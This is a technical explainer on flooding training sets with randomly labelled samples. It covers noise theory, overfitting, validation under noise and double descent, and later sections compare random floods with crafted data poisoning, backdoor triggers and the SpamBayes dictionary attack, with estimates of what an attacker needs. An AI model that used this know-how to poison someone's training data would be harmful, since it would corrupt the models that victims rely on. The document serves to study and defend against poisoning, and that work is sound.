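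Larger batches don't guarantee that a network learns the clean examples first. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses a two-layer network theoretically and predicts that it will fit all the clean samples before the noisy ones. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found the opposite order in small arithmetic tasks and on MNIST when every step used the entire training set. The proposed reason is that a wrongly labelled example can have a larger gradient than a clean one, even if the gradients of wrongly labelled examples partly cancel when summed.

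### What theory guarantees

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that some networks can reach the best possible accuracy without any defence. Under symmetric noise, every label has the same probability P of being wrong, and all the wrong classes are equally likely. The theorem requires P < (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. A flood with uniformly random labels has P = ρ(K − 1)/K, so it meets the condition at any finite α.

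The proof relies on the fact that uniform noise leaves the most likely class unchanged, as the mixture formula showed. If a network is consistent, meaning that its estimates of the noisy probabilities become exact as the dataset grows, its choices therefore become the best possible. Earlier proofs establish consistency for certain networks with fewer weights than training examples, and for some larger networks given suitable starting weights, step sizes and numbers of steps.

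The theorem does not establish how many examples a particular network needs, and a flood causes underfitting by raising that number. Priebe and colleagues also tested small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where accuracy declined very slowly until the share of wrong labels neared the 90% limit. They trained for only three epochs on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10, which left little opportunity for memorisation.

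A later paper, *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025), proves that a family of losses that includes cross-entropy tolerates symmetric noise up to the same limit. It argues that several earlier papers wrongly called cross-entropy non-robust after misreading a proof. Neither result helps a model that is too simple to represent the label probabilities, such as the logistic regression that misclassified half of the grower's leaves even with unlimited data.

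### A partial replication

The closest recent equivalent of the 2017 experiments is a set of image-classification tests by Peng and Jin. They trained longer as they added noise, aiming to show the network the same number of correct labels at every noise level. The noisy labels were always wrong, and they redrew the noise at each pass, so no image had a fixed wrong label for the network to memorise. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

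| Training data | No wrong labels | 50 wrong per 100 correct | 100 wrong per 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 89.2% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.0% | 63.7% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 62.3% | 54.6% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 64.5% | 57.2% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 73.8% | 73.7% | 74.8% |

In Peng and Jin's CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy dropped to 85% at a noise level equivalent to α = 1.25, but Rolnick and colleagues still had 85% at α = 10. One likely reason is that Rolnick's team chose the best learning rate for each noise level, whereas Peng and Jin describe no such search. The studies differ in other ways too, but a grower who doesn't know her data are contaminated will probably get results closer to Peng and Jin's.

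Peng and Jin attribute the resilience of the full ImageNet to its 1.28 million clean examples, and they attribute the slight gain at the highest noise level to the extra training. The number of classes may also have helped, since random errors spread over 1,000 classes rarely coincide. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-100 lost more accuracy than CIFAR-10.

The full ImageNet and its subsets are also hard to compare because Peng and Jin enlarged the batches to stabilise training on the noisy subsets and reduced the number of epochs to match. If an epoch is one pass over the data, as it normally is, the 100-class network at the highest noise level received only a quarter as many correct labels during training as its clean counterpart. The full ImageNet runs had no such reduction. The ten-class result with 50 wrong labels per 100 correct ones avoids this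 problem and still shows a fall of almost eight points, so dataset size seems to matter, though perhaps less than the last column suggests.

### A training budget spent on noise

Many people set the length of training in advance. Suppose the grower's program always processes 100,000 photographs, counting repeats. With only her 1,000 clean photographs, it uses each one 100 times. At α = 9 it uses each one ten times, and at α = 100 about once, so training ends before the model has learned much from the clean photographs. She can restore the original number of repeats by training 1 + α times as long, which takes ten times the computation at α = 9.

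Peng and Jin measured this effect on the full ImageNet by keeping the number of training steps constant. With as many wrong labels as correct ones, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 71.1%, compared with 74.8% when they doubled the training time. Halving the exposure to correct labels therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but the clean model had trained for 300 epochs, and half of that is still a lot of training. A model trained for only a few epochs, or at α = 9, would see each correct label fewer times, so its accuracy could fall further.

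Very high noise can also stop training from converging, as it did in some of Peng and Jin's language-model runs until they used larger batches.

### Models that are too simple

The perceptron scored 40% on MNIST, against 91% for the convolutional network. This suggests that small models aren't safer under label noise, even though they can't memorise thousands of random labels. A perceptron gives each class a single weighted sum of the pixels, so a change that helps with one style of handwriting affects all the others. Under heavy noise, each style has only a slight majority of correct labels to offset these side effects. The logistic regression example in the previous section failed this way. But the MNIST experiment doesn't separate this cause from noisy gradients, which also affect the perceptron.

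Khan and Misri compared their classifier, which has about 395 million parameters, with a logistic regression based on counts of words and character sequences. On clean labels the two were nearly equal, at 86.9% and 85.9%. With 40% of the labels wrong, the large model scored 78.1% and the regression 66.4%. The models also differed in prior training, so the gap cannot be attributed to size alone. The large model had already learned from other text and scored 69.4% before it saw any of these labels, so less of its accuracy depended on them. The regression learned only from these labels, and with so many word and character counts and only 2,818 examples, it may have been overfitting.

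### Settings tuned on contaminated data

Regularisation techniques keep a model simple, for example by penalising large weights, limiting the depth of a decision tree or stopping training early. A setting that suits clean data can be too strong after a flood of uninformative samples. One common penalty is proportional to the size of each weight and keeps the weight at exactly zero unless the data pull on it more strongly than the penalty does. At α = 9, the data's pull on a weight at zero is a tenth of its former strength, so the model may ignore symptoms it would have used before.

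The usual remedy is to try several settings and keep the one that does best on a validation set, a part of the data held back from training. If the grower holds back 2,000 of her 10,000 flooded photographs, 90% of the validation labels are noise too, but Diochnos's formula for expected disagreement implies that the better model still has the higher expected score. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) concludes from a similar argument that even a small noisy validation set is reliable for choosing a model.

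At high flood ratios, that conclusion is too optimistic. Suppose two models disagree on 200 of the 2,000 photographs, and the better one is right on 150 of those, which makes it five percentage points more accurate. At α = 9, its expected lead on the noisy labels is only ten photographs, with a standard deviation of 14. The worse model therefore scores higher about 24% of the time. If the grower compares dozens of settings, chance will often decide which one she keeps.

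Her choice of score also matters, because loss can favour a useless model over a good one. A model that is always right and gives the correct label a probability of 95% has an average loss of 1.38 on these validation labels, while a model that answers 50% for every leaf has a loss of 0.69. Accuracy ranks the two correctly, at 55% and 50%. Stopping when the validation loss starts to rise could also end training while the network is still improving.

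Noise that depends on the input can reverse the ranking of models even with plenty of validation data. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) describes two image classifiers trained and validated with 40% of such noise. The one with the lower validation score (45.9%) scored higher on clean labels (69.9%). An attacker who floods only certain kinds of leaf might cause a similar reversal. In less extreme conditions, *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) found that most of the training methods it compared performed better after tuning on clean validation labels. *crowd-hpo* (2025), which studies tuning with labels from crowds of annotators, cites earlier evidence that even a little noise in the validation signal can lead to substantially worse settings.

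Tuning can also lead to underfitting when it works as intended. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), cross-validation, which repeats validation on different parts of the data, selected smaller ensembles of decision trees as random label noise increased. This is reasonable while the noise is present, because complex models would fit more of it, but simpler models may miss rare diseases and fine distinctions. If the grower later removes the uninformative samples but keeps the settings she chose with them present, her model may still miss those diseases and distinctions in clean data.

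## Overfitting: when the model memorises the noise

A model that trains for long enough to learn the real pattern may then learn the random labels too. Because each of those labels was assigned to one photograph by chance, a model that reproduces it will probably misclassify new leaves that look similar. This can happen even with a very simple classifier that requires no training.

### Copying the nearest label

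The one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new photograph the label of the most similar photograph in the training set. Under an in-distribution flood, that neighbour is uninformative with probability ρ, and a uniformly random label is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of classes. A task that would otherwise be free of error therefore acquires an error of

ρ(1 − 1/K).

With ten classes and α = 1, this is 45%. The training error is zero, because every training photograph is its own nearest neighbour. More data in the same proportions brings the nearest neighbour closer, but that neighbour is still just as likely to have a random label.

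Taking the most common label among several neighbours removes most of the error. Suppose the ten nearest photographs all truly belong to the same class as the new one. At α = 1 with ten classes, each has the correct label with probability 55% and any particular wrong label with probability 5%, so the vote is wrong only about 4% of the time. A larger dataset doesn't reduce that 4% unless the number of neighbours also grows. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon et al., 2022) notes that increasing it with the logarithm of the number of samples is enough.

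### Networks can fit labels that have no pattern

Neural networks don't store their training examples, so it's less obvious that they can memorise individual labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) tested this by giving every training image in CIFAR-10 a random label. A network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on those labels and 9.8% on the test set, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored 85.8% on the test set. The learning rate schedule was the same in both cases, and training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor.

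On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels for about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, but its test accuracy was 0.11%. It still learned 91.2% of the random labels when the researchers penalised large weights and used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training.

A network doesn't have to be very large to memorise arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can exactly reproduce any labelling of n inputs, each described by d numbers. If the grower's 10,000 flooded photographs have 100 × 100 pixels in three colours, d is 30,000 and 50,000 weights are enough. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, but in the experiments, ordinary training found them in larger networks.

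The same researchers also tested partial noise by replacing each CIFAR-10 label with a random class with probability p, so the noise share was p. The networks fitted every training set perfectly, and their test error rose steadily towards 90% as p approached 1. Replacing labels also removes clean samples, so these errors are probably higher than a flood with the same noise share would cause.

### Patterns first, noise later

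A network that can memorise all its training data still tends to learn the shared pattern first. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Validation accuracy rose, peaked while training accuracy was still low, then declined as the networks fitted the random labels. At 80% noise there were four randomly labelled images for each clean one, as in a flood with α = 4.

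Arpit and colleagues trained a network for one epoch from 100 different starting points and checked its predictions on 1,000 examples. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly almost every time and many others wrongly almost every time. With random data, examples differed much less in how often the network classified them correctly. This suggests that a few simple patterns account for many of the real examples, whereas the network has to fit random examples more or less one by one.

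One explanation is that gradients from clean labels add up within a few epochs, while those from random labels largely cancel. However, each photograph keeps the same label throughout training, so over many epochs the small updates from a random label accumulate in weights that respond mainly to that photograph. The network also makes fewer errors on clean examples as it learns the pattern, so their gradients shrink and the random labels account for more of each training step.

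Arpit and colleagues measured the proportion of validation images whose predicted class changed after a tiny alteration. It rose sharply as the networks moved from fitting real data to fitting noise. To fit thousands of isolated exceptions, a network has to draw a more intricate boundary between the classes, which leaves some new images on the wrong side.

Early stopping ends training when accuracy on new data is near its peak, before the network has memorised much. Mallinar and colleagues trained identical networks on a two-class version of MNIST, some for one epoch and others until they fitted every label. With more data, the error of the briefly trained networks approached zero despite the noise, while the error of the others levelled off at a higher value. Larger networks behaved similarly on photographs of house numbers, but the researchers used the best possible stopping point, which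 anyone training a model would have to find.

Flooded validation data makes that point hard to find, and makes it harder to choose the best values for other settings. At α = 9 with coin-toss labels, a drop in true accuracy from 100% to 80% lowers the validation score by only two percentage points. The same drop would be obvious on a trusted set of 200 samples.

Early stopping also relies on the network learning the pattern before it memorises the noise. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports the opposite order for full-batch training. In that case, stopping early could leave the grower with a model that has memorised noise but has not yet learned to recognise disease.

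### Diagnosing memorisation from training accuracy

A model that has learned the pattern perfectly and memorised nothing agrees with every clean label and, by chance, with 1/K of the random ones. Its accuracy on the flooded training set is therefore about

(1 − ρ) + ρ/K.

The expected share of correct labels is 55% for two classes at α = 9, and also for ten classes at α = 1. Training accuracy clearly above this share means the model has memorised some of the noise. About 5,500 of the grower's 10,000 flooded labels are correct, so a network that reproduces 7,000 of the 10,000 must have learned at least 1,500 wrong ones. Random variation in the number of correct labels is only about 50.

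A score at or below 55% doesn't rule out memorisation, because the model might have learned only part of the pattern and raised its score by memorising labels. The formula also requires an estimate of ρ. If the grower has none, she can hold back some of the flooded data from training and compare the model's score on it with its score on the data it trained on. A model that has learned only the pattern scores about 55% on both parts. One that behaves like the nearest-neighbour classifier scores 100% on the photographs it trained on and about 50.5% on those held back.

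This diagnostic fails on a single-label flood. At α = 9, if half of the grower's own leaves are healthy, a model that always predicts "healthy" scores 95% in training without memorising any photographs. It also scores 95% on held-out flooded data, so comparing the two scores doesn't reveal the problem either.

The training loss provides a similar check. Mallinar and colleagues trained a network to predict a constant from noisy measurements of it. The test error fell almost to the lowest possible value, then began to rise once the training error dropped below the noise level. The training error can drop that far only if the network has started to fit the noise. For a coin-toss flood with two classes and α = 9, the corresponding threshold is the average loss of 0.688 calculated in the previous section.

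### Double descent

The test error doesn't always keep rising as a model fits more noise. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained image networks of many sizes for up to 4,000 epochs, with as many as 20% of the labels wrong. As the networks got larger, the test error fell, rose to a peak and then fell again. The peak came at the interpolation threshold, where a network can only just fit every training label. On CIFAR-10, the test error plateaued at the threshold when the labels were clean, but peaked there when the researchers added label noise. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025), reviewing this work, notes that the peak gets higher as the noise ratio increases.

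Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that at the threshold there is effectively only one way for the network to fit all the labels, and fitting the wrong ones distorts its predictions on other images. A larger network can fit the same labels in many ways, and stochastic gradient descent can find one where the wrong labels affect predictions only in small regions around the mislabelled images. They describe this as an intuition for deep networks, supported by theory only for linear models.

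Training a network for longer has a similar effect to making it larger. Nakkiran and colleagues define effective model complexity as the largest number of samples on which a training procedure reaches nearly zero training error. Larger networks and longer runs both increase this complexity, and test error peaks when it is close to the number of training samples. In a large enough network, test error therefore falls, rises and falls again during a single run. In a medium-sized network that can barely fit the data, it falls and then rises, so early stopping helps. A network too small to fit the data keeps improving as it trains.

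A flood can push a model towards the peak by enlarging the training set. Suppose the grower's network and training schedule can fit about 10,000 labels. With 1,000 clean photographs, her network is well past the threshold, but a flood with α = 9 puts it at the threshold. Random labels are harder to fit than clean ones, so a smaller flood might be enough to reach the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues observed a related effect without added noise, in which 4.5 times as much translation data made some language models worse.

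They did not test high noise shares. Their noisy labels were always wrong, so with ten classes their highest noise level corresponds to a noise share of about 22%, or α = 0.29. The peak also usually disappears when training is stopped at the best point, because the network has not yet fitted every label.

### When a perfect fit does little harm

Mallinar and colleagues classify learning methods by how their test error changes as a noisy dataset grows. If the error approaches the lowest possible value, the overfitting is benign. If it settles between that value and the error of random guessing, the overfitting is tempered, as in the nearest-neighbour example. If a classifier's error rises to that of random guessing, or a regression's error grows without limit, the overfitting is catastrophic.

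Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a perfect fit is benign for a linear model with more weights than training samples. Many sets of weights then fit the labels exactly, and their analysis assumes that training picks the one with the smallest weights. They proved that noise adds a test error of the order of

σ²(k*/n + n/R),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels and n is the number of training samples. The other two quantities describe how the inputs vary. List the independent directions of variation from the largest variance, λ₁, to the smallest. Then k* is the smallest k for which the total variance in the directions after k is at least bn times λₖ₊₁, the largest variance among them, where b is a constant. R is the effective number of directions left after the first k*:

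R = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ², with both sums over i > k*.

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, R is simply how many there are.

The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* weights from noisy data. The term n/R is the error from memorising the noise, which the model spreads over the remaining directions. If these directions far outnumber the samples, each holds only a little of the noise, and new inputs vary so little along each that the predictions barely change. The total variance in these directions, divided by λ₁, must also be small compared with n, or the model will distort the true pattern.

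For example, suppose the inputs have ten directions with a variance of 1 and a million with a variance of 0.0001. With 10,000 samples and a moderate b, k* is 10 and R is about a million, so the noise adds an error of about 0.011σ². If there were only 20,000 low-variance directions, the added error would be of the same order as σ².

Even the favourable case may fail under a heavy flood. If the labels are +1 and −1, a coin-toss flood with α = 9 shrinks the pattern to a tenth of its size. The pattern's variance falls to about 0.01, and σ² rises to about 0.99. An added error of 0.011 is then about as large as the pattern's variance. This comparison is rough because the theorem doesn't specify the constants.

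Memorising more labels also requires larger weights. *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (Yang, Bai and Mei, 2021) studies a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. In the limit of very many features, fitting noisy labels exactly requires weights whose squared size grows in proportion to the number of samples, but the squared size stays bounded when the labels are clean.

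Deep networks trained to fit every label seem to be tempered. Mallinar and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into animals and vehicles and found that the harm from wrong labels persisted as the training set grew. Across their classification experiments, the error on clean test images seemed to approach the proportion of wrong training labels, though they had no theoretical explanation for this and none of their datasets was very large. For a flood with uniformly random labels, the proportion of wrong labels is ρ(1 − 1/K), which is also the error of the nearest-neighbour classifier. The second fall in double descent may therefore not bring the error back to the level reached with clean labels.

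### Why static is cheaper to memorise than leaves

With a nearest-neighbour classifier, the damage from a flood of randomly labelled samples depends on how closely they resemble real inputs. If a contributor uploads pure static, no static image will be the nearest neighbour of a real leaf, so the classifier never copies those labels. But a randomly labelled photograph of a real leaf can be the nearest neighbour of many new leaves, and the classifier then copies its label to all of them.

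Neural networks seem to benefit from a similar separation. Zhang and colleagues found that networks began to fit random labels sooner when the images were random pixels than when they were real photographs. They suggest that random images are further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier to give each its own label. This may partly explain why white noise did no measurable harm in the experiments by Rolnick and colleagues.

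Arpit and colleagues also compared networks of different sizes. On MNIST, networks trained on noisy data had to be larger to reach their best validation accuracy, perhaps because the extra capacity let them fit the noise without disturbing what they had learned from real digits. The same was true on CIFAR-10 when the researchers replaced images with static. When they randomised the labels of real CIFAR-10 images, they found no relationship between size and validation accuracy, so extra capacity can't be relied on to protect a network from mislabelled photographs.

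Zhao and colleagues state in their survey that deep networks can memorise outliers or poisoned samples without losing much accuracy on ordinary inputs. That is plausible for static or for a backdoor with an unusual trigger, but it doesn't apply to an in-distribution flood, because those samples resemble ordinary inputs.

### What decides between underfitting and overfitting

The amount of clean data limits a model's best possible performance, because early stopping can't help with kinds of input for which the random labels have made a wrong label the most common one. The model's size determines whether it can memorise the randomly labelled samples. If it can, the outcome depends mainly on training time.

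The table shows idealised results for a coin-toss flood with α = 9 and enough clean data to learn the pattern perfectly. A network that fits every label is assumed to behave like the nearest-neighbour classifier.

| Model and training | Accuracy on flooded training labels | Accuracy on clean test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Large network, stopped too soon | 52.5% | 75% |
| Large network, stopped at its best | 55% | 100% |
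| Large network, trained until it fits every label | 100% | 55% |
| Model too simple for the pattern, trained for any length of time | 52.5% | 75% |

More training would help the large network, while the simple model needs more capacity, even though the first and last rows show the same scores.

A very large flood can cause underfitting again. Arpit and colleagues found that networks took much longer to memorise noise as the dataset grew, and they point out that capacity eventually runs out. They tested this with static, and mislabelled photographs are probably harder to memorise. Memorisation also has a limit when the flood consists of exact copies, because a network can't give the same photograph two different answers. Rolnick and colleagues mostly used such copies, but fresh images made little difference, so the copies alone probably don't explain why their networks did so well.

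Training longer to fix underfitting can cause overfitting. If the grower trains ten times as long at α = 9 so that the network again sees each clean photograph 100 times, it will also see each of the 9,000 random labels 100 times. If she checks the model's accuracy on a trusted set during the longer run, she can keep the version from before that accuracy began to fall.

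## How random floods compare with crafted poison

The effects of randomly labelled samples mostly cancel out, so an attacker who can add only a few gains little. An attacker who knows the victim's model and data can choose samples that all push the model the same way. Several papers measure the difference by testing both attacks on the same learner.

### One extra digit

A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a flat boundary, placed to leave the widest possible gap on either side. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, trained one on 100 MNIST images to tell two digits apart, such as 7 and 1. They then added a single mislabelled digit to the training set, which an algorithm had gradually altered to raise the error on 500 other images. The SVM's error was 2–5% with the unaltered mislabelled digit and 15–20% with the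 altered one.

All 100 original images were kept, so α was only 0.01. The ordinary digit was always mislabelled, whereas a label chosen by coin toss would be right half the time, so an uninformative sample would probably do even less harm than this baseline. However, 100 images is a tiny training set, the figures come from example runs, and the results varied widely when the researchers repeated the experiment with other images. They also assumed that the attacker could choose the label and knew both the learning algorithm and the training data. They call knowledge of the training data a generally unrealistic assumption, but suggest that an attacker could use similar data instead.

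### Why crafted samples add up

Suppose each added sample moves the boundary one small step in one of two directions. As with the votes in the earlier example, N random samples typically move it a net distance of only √N steps, possibly in a helpful direction. N crafted samples that all push the same way move it N steps, so 100 crafted samples move it as far as 10,000 random ones typically do. An attacker who also chooses the inputs can make each step larger, since an SVM's boundary depends only on the samples close to it or on the wrong side of it.

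A balanced flood also dilutes the clean labels, but at α = 0.03 this reduces the correct label's lead by only about 3%.

Finding samples that work together is difficult. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) describes it as one optimisation inside another. The attacker looks for the samples that cause the most errors on clean data, but to evaluate each candidate he must work out what the victim's model would learn from it. Choosing which existing labels to flip raises the same problem. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) tests optimised label flips on SVMs. It notes that these attacks assume the attacker has perfect knowledge of the model's settings and training data, and treats them as a worst case for the defender.

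### Three per cent poison in a neural network

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, added three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones. In their own attack, a second neural network generated the poisoned images, which kept their correct labels and looked similar to clean ones. For comparison, they tested ordinary images with changed labels. The table shows how many percentage points each approach lowered test accuracy by.

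| Dataset and model | Accuracy without poison | Drop from relabelled images | Drop from crafted images | Time to craft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | 1.1 hours |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 | 15 hours |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 | 75 hours |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 4.29 | 42 hours |
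| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 | 162 hours |

The relabelled images only approximate a random flood, because their labels followed a fixed rule. On MNIST, the researchers changed each label y to 10 − y, so every 3 became a 7, while the fives kept their correct label. The smallest drops in accuracy are also too small to give a reliable ratio, since a drop of 0.01 percentage points is one image in a test set of 10,000. In addition, only the crafted results are averages over several runs. Even so, crafted images clearly did more damage than relabelled ones to all four neural networks, though they did less than twice as much damage to logistic regression.

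A rough comparison with Peng and Jin's CIFAR-10 experiments suggests that one crafted image did about as much harm as 20 uninformative ones. Their network lost 6.1 points, slightly more than the ResNet-18 in the table, when there were 50 wrong labels for every 100 correct ones. With ten classes, a uniformly random flood produces that mixture at α = 0.59, while the crafted poison had α = 0.03. The two studies trained their networks differently, however, and a random flood would need to be larger still to do the same harm to a network tuned for noise, like those of Rolnick and colleagues.

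### Crafted poison that fails

Crafted poison is much less effective against a learner it doesn't suit. Lu and colleagues also tested older attacks, including an improved version of one called Min-max. It matched their own attack against logistic regression, lowering accuracy by 2.79 points, but lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by only 0.06 points. The original Min-max attack slightly raised that network's accuracy. Another older attack took 2,153 hours to compute and lowered the network's accuracy by 0.09 points.

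*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) tested crafted, barely visible alterations to CIFAR-10 images that kept their original labels. A ResNet-18 network trained only on the altered images scored 6.25% on ordinary images, below the 10% expected from guessing. With random alterations within the same limits, it scored 90.5%. The crafted alterations added features that a network associates with another class, so the network learned to connect those features with the wrong label.

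That damage depended on having no unaltered images. When 10% of the images were clean, the network reached 85.3% accuracy, compared with 82.3% when Fowl and colleagues trained it on the clean images alone, so the altered images helped slightly. With equal numbers of clean and altered images, the altered ones reduced accuracy by only 0.3 points. The altered images presumably helped in the first case because their labels still matched what they showed, and uninformative samples can't help in this way.

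### Random flips on older kinds of model

Studies of simpler classifiers mostly replace labels instead of adding samples, but their figures can be converted to equivalent values of α. With two classes, flipping a random quarter of the labels has the same effect as assigning random labels to half of the samples, because about half of those labels will be correct by chance. The result resembles a flood with α = 1, but with only half of the original clean data. With ten classes, flipping 20% of 8,000 labels is like adding about 1,780 uninformative samples to 6,220 clean ones, or α = 0.29.

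That last case matches the label-flipping study by Khan and Abusager, in which a linear SVM lost 5.0 points on MNIST, more than the random forest but less than logistic regression. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the SVM lost 5.2 points with 5% of labels flipped, 6.6 with 10% and 6.0 with 20%, while the random forest never lost more than 0.7. The experiments used a single random seed and test sets of 2,000 images each, so chance could account for much of the forest's small losses and for the SVM's slight recovery at 20%.

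Khan and Abusager also planted a backdoor in the same models, with a small white square as the trigger. They altered and relabelled 5% of the training images. The trigger then worked at least 96.7% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.7 points. A backdoor is therefore far more efficient than random labels for an attacker who wants one specific mistake.

Paracha, Arshad and colleagues, in *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, randomly flipped 5% to 25% of the labels in four datasets for detecting network intrusions and malicious software. Decision trees were the most vulnerable overall and random forests the most resilient. They attribute the forests' resilience to averaging over many trees. With 15% of labels flipped in one dataset, a single tree lost 15.0% of its accuracy and a forest lost 8.5%.

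The nearest-neighbour classifier withstood flipped labels better when it consulted more neighbours. On the largest dataset, with a quarter of the labels flipped, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 73.5% with three neighbours, but only from 99.4% to 90.4% with fifteen. If errors were independent and all the neighbours truly belonged to the same class, the majority would be wrong about 16% of the time with three neighbours and 2% with fifteen. The actual losses were larger, perhaps because the flipped labels were unevenly spread among similar records. The paper's other figures need some caution, because its tables of attack success rates have identical rows for two different classifiers on all four datasets, which looks like a copying error.

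Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023), in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, tested eight classifiers on about 216,000 Windows files. They flipped 10% and then 20% of the training labels, with equal percentages in both classes. The nearest-neighbour classifier fell from 97.4% to 86.6% and then 82.2%. An SVM fell from 92.0% to 67.0% with 10% flipped, but scored 75.4% with 20% flipped. One neural network improved from 71.9% to 83.3% with 10% flipped. These results don't give a reliable estimate of the damage, partly because some models performed poorly even without poison. The decision tree scored 59.7% on clean data, while always answering "malware" would have scored about 65%.

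Logistic regression's accuracy in the same study fell from 92.3% to 83.3% and then to 77.6%. An undamaged model would score 83.9% if 10% of the *test* labels were wrong, and 75.4% if 20% were. Aryal and colleagues state that they did not alter the test data, but the similarity between these scores and the reported ones is another reason not to rely on the size of the drop.

The three studies support the claim that an attacker can harm a classifier with random flips without knowing how it works. None of them compares random flips with optimised poison that has the same aim. Because all three replaced labels, their results probably overstate the harm from a flood.

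### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

Statistical spam filters learn from messages marked as spam or legitimate. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a common criticism that spammers could poison these filters by inserting random words. The email security company Postini claimed that ordinary words in spam could eventually cause a filter to block legitimate mail, because users would mark the spam as such and the filter would learn to associate those words with spam.

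Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated an attack of this kind in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They targeted SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, and filled each attack message with an English dictionary of 98,568 words. They added 101 of these messages, 1% of the new total, to 10,000 training messages, half of which were spam. The filter then marked so much legitimate mail as spam or "unsure" that the researchers judged it useless to most people. A list of 90,000 words common in online discussions worked better than the dictionary because it included slang and misspellings.

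SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. If N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers that contain word w, the basic score is

P_S(w) = N_H N_S(w) / [N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w)].

Suppose "greenhouse" appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages. Its score is 0.09, so it suggests that a message is legitimate. After 101 dictionary messages marked as spam are added, the word appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.68. The scores of thousands of other words that are uncommon in the original mail rise in the same way. The scores of very common words change less, because 101 extra appearances increase their counts by a smaller proportion.

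The content was indiscriminate, but its effect was systematic because every message had the same label. If the victim had randomly marked about half of the 101 messages as legitimate, the score for "greenhouse" would have risen only to about 0.35. A larger flood of randomly labelled messages would have brought the score closer to 0.5, where the word would not help distinguish spam from legitimate mail, but it would not have made the word look like evidence of spam.

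The attacker didn't need to control the labels either. The messages really were spam, so a user who labelled them honestly would complete the attack. Nelson and colleagues also point out that SpamBayes scores each word separately, so adding words to a message never weakens the effect of the others. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail can therefore do well by including as many words as possible.

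The 1% share also understates the size of the attack, because it is measured in messages rather than words. At 204 messages, or 2% of the training set, the added text contained 6.4 to 7 times as many words as all the original mail. At 1%, it would have contained more than three times as many.

### Weak per sample, but cheap

The evidence favours crafted poison when an attacker can control only a few per cent of the training set. Lu and colleagues capped the poison at 3% because they expected a real attacker to have limited access, and at that level relabelled images had almost no effect on three of their four neural networks. They conclude that attacks based on the training data alone are weak and often fail against deep networks. A random flood large enough to compensate is also easier to notice, whereas Lu and colleagues designed their crafted images to resemble the training data, partly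 to get them past data filters.

Floods should be taken seriously because they take less knowledge and computation than crafted poison. The strongest attack in the table required knowledge of the victim's model, training procedure and training data, and, for the largest network, 162 hours of computation spread over eight graphics processors. A flood requires none of these. Crafted poison may sometimes work with less knowledge, since the images altered by Fowl and colleagues also defeated network designs other than the one used to make them. However, that attack still needed a network already trained on clean data and the ability to alter the victim's images.

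Small training sets make floods more practical. At the ratio of 20 to one estimated above, a flood would need about 600 random photographs to match 30 crafted ones in the grower's set of 1,000. An attacker could easily upload that many to a page with no limits. In a dataset of a hundred million images, a flood of the same proportion would need about 60 million. Small sets can also be more vulnerable to crafted poison. When Lu and colleagues held the share of poison at 3%, two older crafted attacks became less effective as the training set grew.

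Frequent retraining can leave little clean data in each training run. Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation would retrain its spam filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on all the mail it received. If the grower retrained each week on only the latest uploads, and 200 of those were clean, a contributor could reach α = 9 with 1,800 photographs. The grower could reduce the risk by including her older verified photographs in every run. None of the experiments above tested a coin-toss flood on a system that retrains this way, so this argument rests on the arithmetic of small samples.

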